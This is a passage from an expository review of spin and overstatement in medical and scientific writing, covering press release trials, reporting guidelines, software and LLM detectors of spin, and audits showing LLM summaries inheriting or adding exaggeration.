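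Specific criticism seems to work better, although the supporting study had no control group. In the PCORI reports described earlier, trained editors and outside reviewers objected to particular statements, such as a description of one outcome as "robust", and authors addressed the objections in 85% of the reports that received them.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues used a lenient standard for this figure. A reviewer asked one team to mention a possible source of bias in the abstract. The team mentioned it only in the discussion, but the assessors counted the criticism as addressed. PCORI's editors can also insist on further revisions, so their authority may matter as much as the detail of their comments.

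Ordinary editing changes abstracts too. HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025) describes a study by Kotanidis and colleagues of 496 trial reports submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022. The journal published 156 of them, and other journals published the other 340. Between submission and publication, 59% of the abstracts improved in at least one respect, most often in the conclusion. The share was 72% in five leading general medical journals and 48% elsewhere. But the team judged the abstracts' general quality, not spin, and some authors might have made the same improvements without an editor.

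### Editing press releases before journalists see them

In the Cardiff group's trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent the researchers their health-related releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups: 64 to a change in the causal wording, 79 to an added statement about causality, 80 to both, and 89 to a control edit.

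The wording edit matched the headline and main claims to the study's design. The researchers suggested cautious phrases, such as "may increase" or "is associated with", for observational studies and direct ones, such as "increases" or "can increase", for experiments. The edit could therefore strengthen an overly cautious claim as well as weaken an overstated one.

The researchers used the causality statement to tell journalists what a study's design could show about cause. In a release about wine and cancer, for example, they might add that "this was an observational study, which does not allow us to conclude" that the wine caused the cancer. For a randomized trial, they wrote that such trials are among the best ways to establish cause. They usually put the statement in the main text rather than in a quotation, because press officers had told them that getting a scientist to approve a new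 quotation was rarely practical.

For releases in the control group, the researchers suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Offices therefore received suggestions for releases in every group, and the researchers did not tell them which group a release was in. The offices could accept, adapt or reject any suggestion.

The team then collected news from a week before each release to 28 days after it and found 2,257 items in print, online and on air. Two coders, who did not know the release's group or final text, coded every item and resolved all disagreements. They counted a headline or main claim as matching the evidence if it was cautious about an observational study or strong about an experiment.

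Many drafts needed no edit, and offices turned down about two fifths of the suggestions.

| | Wording edit | Causality statement |
|---|---|---|
| Releases assigned to the edit | 144 | 159 |
| Draft already careful enough | 55 | 48 |
| No causal claim to edit | 30 | – |
| Office adopted the suggestion | 35 | 66 |
| Office did not adopt it | 24 | 45 |

Offices adopted 59% of both kinds of suggestion but accepted only 9 of 22 headline changes. In total, the wording edit changed only 35 of the 144 releases assigned to it (24%), and the causality statement went into 66 of 159 (42%).

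Press officers' own drafts had also become more careful. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the same offices' releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causality, compared with more than 30% of the drafts they sent in during the trial. Adams and colleagues suggest that offices behaved differently because they were in a trial, or that the offices that joined were already changing their practice. Press officers may also have learned from the suggestions. Each office could have releases in all four groups, so someone who accepted a caveat one week might write one unprompted the next, even for a control release. Randomizing whole offices would prevent this, but nine offices are too few for that design.

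### Two analyses of the same trial

Adams and colleagues analysed the news in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the office rejected the edit or the draft never needed one. The as-treated analysis compares them by what the office actually published, so a control release with careful wording counts as careful. The table gives the share of news items with each feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

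| Feature of the news item | Assigned to the edit | Not assigned to it | Published release had the feature | Published release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% (53 to 58) | 52% (50 to 54) | 60% (53 to 67) | 32% (23 to 42) |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% (55 to 69) | 60% (54 to 66) | 67% (61 to 72) | 39% (29 to 50) |
| Causality statement | 15% (11 to 19) | 10% (7 to 14) | 20% (16 to 24) | Under 1% (0 to 1) |

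Only the analysis by assigned group directly supports a causal conclusion, because its groups were formed at random. In the other analysis, the groups depended on press officers' choices, so it has the same weakness as the team's observational studies. The paper itself may have shaped both the press release and the news. Adams and colleagues accept this but point out that journalists are known to work from press releases.

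The analysis by assigned group avoids that problem, but it had little chance of finding an effect because the published releases in the different groups were similar. Among observational studies, 76% of release headlines were cautious in the groups assigned to the wording edit and 70% in the others, a gap of 6 points. When the release headline was cautious, 56% of news headlines about these studies were cautious too, compared with 23% when it was not, a gap of 33 points. Even if the release caused that whole gap, the edit would raise the share of cautious news headlines by only about 2 points (6% of 33).

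The same calculation predicts a gain of about 3 points for main claims and 5 for causality statements. The observed differences by assigned group in the table are 4, 2 and 5 points, so the two analyses are compatible. These small differences are about what we would expect if careful releases produce careful news, but they are also hard to distinguish from no effect. Adams and colleagues found a significant difference only for headlines.

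Even that result is uncertain, because all of the gain came from the group with both edits and the trial was too small to test such combinations reliably. Headlines matched the evidence in 52% of news items for the control edit, 49% for the wording edit alone, 52% for the causality statement alone and 62% for both edits.

The published statistics are also not fully consistent. Adams and colleagues give an interval of 1.2 to 1.9 for the odds ratio, but 56% against 52% gives an odds ratio of only 1.17. The interval instead fits the comparison between both edits and the causality statement alone (62% against 52%, an odds ratio of 1.5). The intervals around the 56% and 52% are also narrower than 2,257 unrelated headlines would produce, when they should be wider because stories about the same release tend to be alike. The trial therefore suggests that the two edits together improve headlines,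 but it gives little support for the wording edit alone.

The causality statement gives the strongest reason to read the as-treated results causally. Only a fifth of news items included one when the press release did, but almost none did when the release left it out. Differences between the underlying studies could hardly explain so large a gap.

### The effect on coverage

Press officers might accept these edits more readily if they knew this did not reduce news coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases assigned to the wording edit attracted at least one news story, the same share as those not assigned to it. For the causality statement, 53% of releases assigned to include it attracted a story, compared with 56% of the rest. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives each comparison a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the trial did not show a loss of coverage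 but can't rule out a modest one.

When releases are grouped by what the press offices actually published, those with matched wording attracted news about as often as the rest. The rates were 58% and 60%, but Adams and colleagues assign them to opposite groups in the abstract and the results. Releases with a causality statement attracted news more often than those without (66% against 52%). Adams and colleagues suggest testing whether caveats make a study seem more credible. But popular studies may have received more careful releases, and the randomized comparison shows no sign of increased news coverage.

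### Before and after the 2014 paper

The Cardiff group's 2014 paper attracted wide attention, and its publication alone may also have influenced press offices. To look for a change, Bratton and colleagues compared releases from January to June 2014, before the paper came out that December, with releases from the same months of 2015. For each period, they sampled up to ten releases from each of the 20 universities in the original study and from the BMJ, which had published it. They removed references to the year so that the coders could not tell which period a text came from.

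The analysis covered 98 releases about observational studies whose papers had not made causal claims. The share of releases that overstated the finding fell from 28% (interval 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). In the news, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Bratton and colleagues show why the news would change less than the releases. They start from the link between releases and news described earlier, rounded to 70% of stories overstating the finding when the release did and 15% when it did not. If the release causes this difference, and if overstated releases attract as much news as others, the expected rates of overstatement in the news are:

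2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%

2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

A fall of 15 points in the releases becomes a fall of only 8 points in the news, because journalists tone down some overstated releases and exaggerate some careful ones. With 322 stories, many of them about the same releases, the study could easily miss a change of that size, so the calculation explains why the result for news could be nonsignificant. Its close match with the observed 30% and 20% is not independent evidence of an effect, because the 70% and 15% come from the same stories and the formula would roughly reproduce the overall rates whether or not releases influence journalists.

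It is also uncertain whether the paper caused the fall in overstatement in the releases. Bratton and colleagues note that others were criticising health news at the time and that press offices may have changed staff. The fall could also be due to chance, since the interval for the odds ratio starts at 1.03, barely above no difference. By a similar measure the rate in 2011 had been 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year, after which the rate would have fallen anyway. Or overstatement may have been rising until the paper reversed the trend. Releases from offices that had not heard of the paper would have helped to separate these explanations.

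### Reporting guidelines for abstracts

Many journals ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should contain. The best known for randomized trials is CONSORT, first published in 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues revised it in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) after surveying 317 researchers, editors, patient representatives and others. The new version has 30 items. One addition is that authors should define who they included in each analysis and in which group, a distinction that made a large difference in the press release trial.

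A companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, addresses spin directly by warning authors not to report only the significant secondary outcomes or subgroup results in the abstract, and not to leave out important harms. Its list for abstracts includes the primary outcome, the result in each group, the effect size and its precision, and the harms.

An author can follow this list and still write a spun conclusion, because the list requires only a "general interpretation of the results" there. The breast cancer abstract discussed earlier gave the hazard ratio and confidence interval for its primary outcome, then called the treatment "at least as effective" as its comparator. The main checklist requires an interpretation consistent with the results, but that item applies to the paper's discussion section.

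The evidence for CONSORT is about how completely authors report their trials, not about spin. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They add that this cannot prove a causal effect, since journals that endorse guidelines may also have stricter editors. They also cite a review of ten studies that found better reporting in abstracts after CONSORT issued its first list for them.

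More complete abstracts might still protect readers. In the Japanese trial, an overstated conclusion did not sway doctors who saw a clear report of the primary outcome. But a guideline can help only if authors use it. MiRoR describes a survey about STROBE, the equivalent guideline for observational studies. Authors did not object to the checklist, but they often had no strong reason to follow it, and many journals did not require it.

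### Reviewer training and study labels

Since reviewers often miss spin, training them is an obvious remedy, and *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* recommends it for reviewers and editors. Researchers have tested training in other reviewing skills, with little success. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers. Some reviewers attended workshops or studied a training package, while others received advice from a senior colleague or saw the editor's rating of their work. On average, these interventions did not improve review quality, but results varied between the trials and the confidence interval was fairly wide.

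*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a more encouraging result from one of those trials, at the BMJ. Reviewers who used a self-taught package found more planted errors in manuscripts than untrained reviewers, but those who attended a workshop did not. The improvement didn't seem to last. The trial did not measure spin, but spotting errors is a similar skill to spotting spin, so the result gives some reason to try short, repeated training.

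Another proposal is to label press releases with the type of study. Some British press offices now state at the top of a release whether the research has passed peer review, whether it was observational or experimental, and whether the subjects were people, animals or cells. The closest test of such a label is the causality statement in the Cardiff trial, which reached the news in a fifth of cases. A label is probably less effective than that statement because it doesn't include an explanation of which conclusions the design supports. Adams and colleagues note that even students who have taken courses in research design struggle to tell which studies can support causal claims. A label might work better for animal research, since readers understand "mice" without explanation, but that is also untested.

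### The remedies ranked

The table ranks the remedies by how strongly the evidence suggests that they reduce spin or exaggeration.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching a release's causal wording to the evidence and adding a causality statement | Randomized trial, 312 releases | Small improvement in news headlines, only with both edits |
| 2 | Specific criticism from trained editors and reviewers | Study without a control group, 64 reports | Authors addressed it in 85% of the criticised reports |
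| 3 | Publicizing the problem | Before-and-after study, 98 releases | Overstated releases fell from 28% to 13% |
| 4 | Short general instructions to authors | Randomized trial, 108 manuscripts | 57% with spin against 63%, not significant |
| 5 | Reporting guidelines | Comparisons of journals and periods | More complete reporting; spin not measured |
| 6 | Reviewer training | Randomized trials of review quality | Little or no lasting benefit; spin not measured |
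| 7 | Study-type labels | No direct test | Unknown |

General instructions rank below two remedies tested in weaker studies because their trial, though sound, gave little reason to expect a benefit. But the instructions require almost no resources, so even a reduction of 6 points would be worthwhile if a larger trial confirmed it.

The order of the second and third remedies is debatable. Authors clearly responded to PCORI's criticism, whereas nobody knows why press releases improved in 2015. But the criticism had no visible effect on the journal articles from the same projects, which more people probably read. A journal could test specific criticism by having a trained editor mark the spin in every abstract, then sending the marked passages to a randomly chosen half of the authors. The journal could then compare how many of the marked faults those authors corrected with how many the other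 authors corrected without help.

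## Detecting spin and exaggeration by software

Hand coding is so slow that even the Cardiff group's largest samples covered only a few hundred press releases. Software that applied a codebook about as well as people do could check tens of thousands of texts, or every abstract submitted to a journal.

A person checking for spin finds the primary outcome, looks up its result, and decides whether the conclusion fits that result. Early programs handled these steps separately. They extracted phrases such as the name of the primary outcome, matched phrases that mean the same thing, and classified sentences, for example as causal or correlational. More recently, researchers have asked an LLM to judge a whole abstract for spin.

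### How to score a detector

Researchers test a detector on texts that people have already coded. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of texts with spin that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of texts without spin that it correctly leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain spin. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

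A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low.

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 abstracts, of which 400 contain spin. It flags 360 of those and 60 of the others, so its precision is 86% and its F1 is 0.88. If only 50 of the 1,000 contained spin, the same detector would flag 45 of them and 95 others. Its precision would fall to 32% and its F1 to 0.47.

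A test set with equal numbers of good and bad examples can therefore make a detector look much better than it will be in use. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports a drop in precision in a different task, selecting relevant studies for systematic reviews. The LLMs reached a precision of up to 0.93 on a balanced set of 800 abstracts, but the best combinations of model and prompt stayed below 0.10 on 119,695 real search results, most of which were irrelevant.

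### Finding a missing primary outcome

In *DeSpin*, Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020) described the first software for detecting spin. They considered spin too complex for a single yes-or-no classification, so their program looked for three faults in the abstracts of randomized trials: replacing or playing down the primary outcome, claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant difference, and stressing improvement within one group.

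To check whether the abstract reported the primary outcome, the program extracted that outcome from the paper and the trial's public registration, then compared it by meaning with every outcome in the abstract. In one example, the primary outcome was overall survival. The abstract reported that the treatment raised the "R0 resection rate", the share of operations that leave no detectable tumour behind, "although it failed to demonstrate a survival benefit". The program should match "survival" with "overall survival" and find that the primary outcome is reported. It should still flag the sentence, because the primary outcome appears only in a clause that begins with "although".

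The program used a simpler rule for equivalence, flagging any statement that two treatments were similar unless the paper described an equivalence or noninferiority trial. That rule should catch "as effective as" in the breast cancer abstract discussed earlier.

Koroleva and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.88 for extracting primary outcomes, 0.79 for extracting reported outcomes and 0.90 for matching them. But each step depends on the one before, so errors add up. Recall was 90%, 78% and 91%, so if errors were independent, all three steps would succeed only about 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because the team scored extraction word by word. A program that overlooks an outcome in the abstract will also raise a false alarm by reporting it as missing. The team did not score the final verdicts on spin, which it left to the user.

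*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) repeated the matching step with LLMs that had no special training for it, using the pairs of outcomes that Koroleva's group had labelled. "Log HbA1c", a measure of blood sugar, matches "glycaemic control", but "blood pressure" does not match "systolic BP", because the reported outcome covers only part of the primary one. The four models were OLMo-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, BioMistral-7B-DARE and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all free to download and small enough to run on a single graphics card.

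A majority vote of three models reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the best single method that only measured text similarity. The vote was right for 90% of pairs, but answering "no match" every time would have been right for 79%, because only 21% of the pairs matched.

Koroleva's group had earlier reached 0.87 to 0.90 by training BERT models, an older and smaller kind of language model, on labelled pairs. Their version of the data was easier, however, because it still contained 247 duplicate pairs, which Ajdovec and colleagues removed. A trained model can do well on a duplicate because its training data included the same pair.

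The prompt's wording also affected the LLMs' results. Adding an instruction to reject partly reported outcomes raised OLMo's F1 from 0.72 to 0.75 but lowered Llama's recall from 0.58 to 0.33. When the models were asked to explain their answers, about one explanation in ten contained invented content.

Larger models do much better on a related task. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini to compare the outcomes in the original registrations of 150 trials with those in the latest versions. The models correctly paired 821 of 829 outcomes (99.0%). They detected changes in outcomes with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a precision of 0.95, and cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. But registries list outcomes in separate fields, so the models did not have to find them in running prose. Many of the changes only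 filled in missing details, so not every change is a fault.

### Comparing the strength of two claims

In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used the Cardiff group's hand coding to build an exaggeration detector. They collected 663 pairs of claims, each with an abstract's main claim and the matching claim from the press release. The press release's claim was stronger in 144 pairs, weaker in 113 and equally strong in 406. They reduced the Cardiff scale to four levels: no relationship, correlation, conditional cause and cause.

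One version of the detector received both sentences and predicted directly whether the release exaggerated. Another graded each sentence separately and compared the grades, as the Cardiff coders had done. The second version scored higher, with a best macro-F1 of 0.61 compared with 0.47 for the first. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. A program that always answered "equally strong" would be right for 61% of the pairs but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.25.

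The programs had most trouble with direct causal claims, especially when an effect was stated as definite in one text and with "might" in the other. This weakness is serious because readers in the Cardiff experiments saw a clear difference between "increases" and "might increase".

*Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.89 for a program that grades single sentences on a similar four-level scale. The researchers trained BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on 3,061 sentences. They ran it on 81,132 conclusions, too many to code by hand, and classified 31.0% as causal.

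The gap between 0.89 and 0.61 arises partly because comparing two sentences is harder than grading one, since an error in either grade can make the comparison wrong. But Wright and Augenstein's best scores for grading single sentences were still only 0.65 for press releases and 0.67 for abstracts. They had trained on many of the same sentences as the BioBERT researchers but tested on the Cardiff group's, which came from different texts and were graded by different coders. A detector can evidently do well on texts like those it was trained on and much worse on others.

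### Asking an LLM for a verdict

The codebook can serve as the prompt for an LLM. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes an example for computer science papers. The LLM receives a list of claims from a paper and an "evidence sheet" with the paper's methods and results. It labels each claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation or not covered. A claim is overstated if the results support only a weaker or narrower version, for instance if the authors write "consistently" but the results vary. Under the prompt's rules, the authors' own judgements don't count as evidence, even if the sheet repeats them, because an overstatement in the paper could otherwise count as support for itself.

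In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, the psychiatrist Roy Perlis gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. He first tested it on the 60 abstracts from the SPIIN trial, half with spin and half rewritten without it, and had the model score each one four times. It flagged the abstracts with spin every time (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged rewritten abstracts in 10 of 120 attempts (a reported specificity of 91%). In June 2024 he ran it on 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 296 (44.6%) as having possible or probable spin.

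If the error rates from the test also applied to the psychiatry abstracts, about 40% of them would actually contain spin. There are several reasons to doubt that those rates applied, including the small size of the test. Scoring 60 abstracts four times does not provide 240 independent tests, and even a perfect result on 30 spun abstracts is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 88%.

The test was also unusually easy, because a set of spun and rewritten abstracts contains few borderline cases and the rewriting followed a formula. The rewritten breast cancer abstract concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than" its comparator, and a second rewritten abstract printed by Yun and colleagues, on cervical screening, uses the same words. Searching for that phrase would tell the two versions apart in both pairs.

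All 60 SPIIN abstracts were about cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, whereas the psychiatry sample included successful trials and 134 meta-analyses. The SPIIN abstracts had also been public for years, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been trained on them. A model could still recognize a trial by its numbers if the treatment names were hidden. Yun and colleagues found that 22 LLMs had an average accuracy of 0.60 on less familiar abstracts from other specialties, compared with 0.67 on SPIIN.

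The test was a good reason to try GPT-4 Turbo on psychiatry abstracts, but it doesn't justify treating 44.6% as a measured rate of spin. To measure the rate, people would have to code a random sample of those abstracts without seeing the model's answers.

The comparisons between groups of abstracts have the same weakness. Perlis found lower odds of spin in trials than in meta-analyses, but the model may wrongly flag meta-analyses more often, and the test did not include any. He also found that the odds of spin fell by about 8% with each later year of publication (odds ratio 0.92, interval 0.87 to 0.97). Authors may have become more careful, or the style of abstracts may have changed in ways that affect the model's errors.

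Much stronger models have come out since GPT-4 Turbo and would probably make fewer mistakes. Tests on the SPIIN abstracts could show little of that improvement, though, because GPT-4 Turbo already scored close to the maximum.

### The conclusion-alone test

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) tested for spin without asking a model about it directly. They gave the model only the conclusion of an abstract and asked whether the trial had met its primary outcome, then asked again with the whole abstract. If the answer changes from success to failure, the conclusion has probably made the trial look better than it was. In the invented migraine trial, "The tablet is an effective option for patients with migraine" suggests success, but the results show that the trial missed its primary outcome.

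People agree much more readily on whether a trial succeeded than on whether an abstract contains spin. Two coders agreed on the result of 243 of 250 cancer trials (97.2%), and the seven disagreements were all simple mistakes. The trials came from seven leading journals, and each had two groups and one primary outcome. Of these, 146 had succeeded and 104 had failed.

The table shows the F1 scores for recognizing successful trials.

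| Text given to the model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions only | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Methods and conclusions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Methods, results and conclusions | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Title and whole abstract | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

These scores don't measure how well the models detected spin. The evidence for that comes from ten failed trials that o1 classified as successful when given only the conclusion but correctly when given the whole abstract. Six of the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in the primary outcome, but only in a subgroup. Another mentioned improved secondary outcomes and the unimproved primary outcome without making clear which outcome was primary.

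The other two were false alarms. Their conclusions correctly stated which treatment had done better, but o1 apparently mistook the control treatment for the new one. One trial, in children with leukaemia, found better survival with total body irradiation plus etoposide, which was the control treatment. The other found zoledronic acid superior to the newer option, ibandronic acid, for breast cancer that had spread to the bones. Telling the model which treatment was being tested would probably prevent this mistake.

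In eight of the ten cases where the answer changed, the conclusion had a real problem. As a comparison, the researchers checked ten randomly chosen failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, and only one had a similar fault. Only one researcher sorted the ten conclusions where the answer had changed, so another person might have judged some differently.

The test probably misses most spin. It flagged 8 of the 104 failed trials (8%), while human coders have usually found spin in the conclusions of about half of such trials. Leading cancer journals may publish less spin, but the test also can't detect a conclusion that admits the failure and recommends the treatment anyway. It is better suited to finding severe cases, in which readers would not learn that the trial had failed.

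Koechli and colleagues note that the models may have seen some of the abstracts in training, but think this matters less for changed answers than for the F1 scores. Such exposure could still hide spin, because a model that has memorized a trial's failure will answer correctly even from a misleading conclusion, so its answer won't change. A model that reasons well could also answer correctly, by inferring failure from a conclusion that doesn't mention the primary outcome.

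The team used version 0125 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1. Companies have since released stronger models, so repeating the test with a newer one might produce fewer flags even if the abstracts were no better. Koechli's team suggest asking whether the result for the primary outcome is clearly recognizable in the conclusion, which would avoid some of this problem.

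### Overstatement in machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers usually have no primary outcome to check, so software that detects exaggeration in them needs another standard. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared claims in the abstract and introduction with evidence from the rest of the paper. They extracted 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight LLMs scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the peer reviewers' comments.

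The researchers then trained smaller models to predict these scores. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and is lower if a model's scores are consistently too high or too low. Training raised the coefficient for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.32 to 0.58. GPT-5-mini reached 0.49 without special training.

James and colleagues checked that the trained model responds to wording by writing several versions of one claim and keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while one that described the same effect as "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

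However, the scores the models learned to predict came from other LLMs. Two people checked only 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at 0.62 on a measure similar to kappa. If all eight LLMs miss some kind of overstatement, a model trained on their scores will learn to miss it too and still appear accurate.

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured how boldly authors write about a given set of results. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, they had an LLM write 30 new abstracts from the paper's methods and results, using personas that ranged from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to famous researchers. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one in each pair that made stronger claims.

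The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each abstract a strength. If two abstracts have strengths a and b, the first has the following probability of winning a comparison:

P = a / (a + b)

An abstract three times as strong as another should win a comparison with it 75% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on 88.4% of 69 pairs of abstracts. Comparing abstracts also produced more finely graded scores than asking an LLM to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10, which gave mostly twos and threes.

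The average score rose sharply after 2023. Among submissions from 2024 and 2025, LLMs had written an estimated 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. Qiu and colleagues conclude that LLM writing tools largely drove the rise, citing their finding that two thirds of their personas wrote more boldly than the human authors. But the link between LLM use and boldness is observational, and researchers who like bold claims may also be quicker to use LLMs. A high score also doesn't establish spin, because even the boldest of the 31 abstracts may claim no more than the results support.

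## Audits of AI summaries of single papers

An LLM's summary can overstate findings because the LLM repeats spin from its source or because it strengthens the source's claims. A more faithful model would fix only the second problem, so the first needs a different remedy.

### Spin that passes into the summary

Yun and colleagues studied inherited spin by giving 22 LLMs both versions of the 30 abstracts from the SPIIN trial. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small medical models, all released by the end of 2024.

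When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. Among the models that are free to download, those with extra training on medical text did no better than general ones, averaging 63% and 64% respectively.

The models then answered the same questions as the SPIIN clinicians, including how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, the models rated this likelihood 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models, including those best at detecting spin, had a larger difference than the clinicians. A model can evidently identify spin when asked about it and still give a much higher rating when the prompt doesn't mention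 it.

The ratings differ partly because the two versions report different facts. One pair describes a trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The original emphasizes that the addition helped find more precancerous changes in women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%, P = .035 on a one-sided test). The rewrite gives the nonsignificant result for all women (21.8% against 19.9%, P = .143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the original and 3 for the rewrite, and a careful reader might also rate them differently. But the clinicians read the same pairs, so the facts alone can't explain why the models' ratings differed so much more than the clinicians' did.

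Yun's team also had each model rewrite the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three LLMs then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They rated benefit higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The spin had therefore carried over into the summaries. The differences were close to those for the original abstracts, and Yun and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models amplified the spin or only passed it on.

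The size of the effect depended more on which LLM judged the summaries than on which one wrote them. No human read the summaries, and the judges belonged to the same group of models that had responded strongly to spin in the abstracts. The results are good evidence that spin carries over from abstracts to summaries, but they can't show how much it would mislead a patient. The effect on patients could be considerable, since spin in news stories raised their ratings by about two points. A summary for a child also has little room for the detailed results that seem to have kept the Japanese doctors from being misled by overstated conclusions.

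### Prompts that warn about spin

Yun's team tried three ways of reducing the effect. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, showed it its own earlier judgement of whether it did, or asked it to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The table shows how much higher the models rated the treatment's benefit when the abstract had spin.

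| Prompt | SPIIN abstracts | 150 other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Correct label supplied | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Model's own label supplied | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Looking for spin first worked best on the SPIIN abstracts, although the remaining difference was larger than the clinicians'. In the colposcopy example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's ratings from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2. On the other abstracts, it helped less than the correct label did, which a user would not normally have. The models' own labels made no difference on those abstracts, perhaps because only 60% were right.

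A smaller difference doesn't always mean better judgement. A model that gave every treatment a 2 would show no effect of spin, but its ratings would be useless. The researchers tested these prompts only on ratings, so it is unclear whether "look for spin first" would produce a more accurate summary.

### Abstracts as sources and as training material

Copyright and paywalls can limit a model to a paper's abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined what such a model would miss. GPT-OSS 120B, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2025, read 14,149 full articles from eight journals and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

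In six of the journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to health care, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were similar. A model given only the abstract would therefore often miss the authors' most cautious statement of their finding.

Thelwall did not test any summaries, and all the journals came from one publisher, MDPI. No human checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that human checking was unnecessary because the question was how an LLM would interpret the text, but another LLM might interpret it differently.

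Abstracts can also affect summaries through training. Developers often train and test summarizing models on pairs of papers and abstracts, treating the abstract as the ideal summary. If those abstracts overstate results, a model could learn to do the same, even when the paper it is summarizing reports them accurately. Tests that score summaries by their similarity to the abstract would then reward the overstatement.

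*Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) used four automatic measures to check how well 10,000 biomedical articles supported their own abstracts. Support varied widely. On a measure that looks for errors sentence by sentence, the average score was 0.85 out of 1, but the lowest tenth scored below 0.67. Models trained on the best-supported abstracts did better than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

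The four measures often disagreed about which abstracts were good, and one barely correlated with the others. They also compared each abstract with the text of its article, which may contain the same spin. Choosing abstracts by these scores could remove unsupported statements from the training data, but not spin that appears throughout a paper.

### Generalizations that the model adds

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest audit of overstatement added by AI summaries. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs, of which 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 on 100 full medical articles. Like the Cardiff group, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the authors' own claims and did not check whether the data supported those claims.

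They classified a text as generalized if its statements about results contained at least one of three features:

- an unquantified statement about a whole category, known as a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act, such as advising a therapy for a group of patients

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". Two people coded the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing who or what wrote them. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, higher than in most studies of spin.

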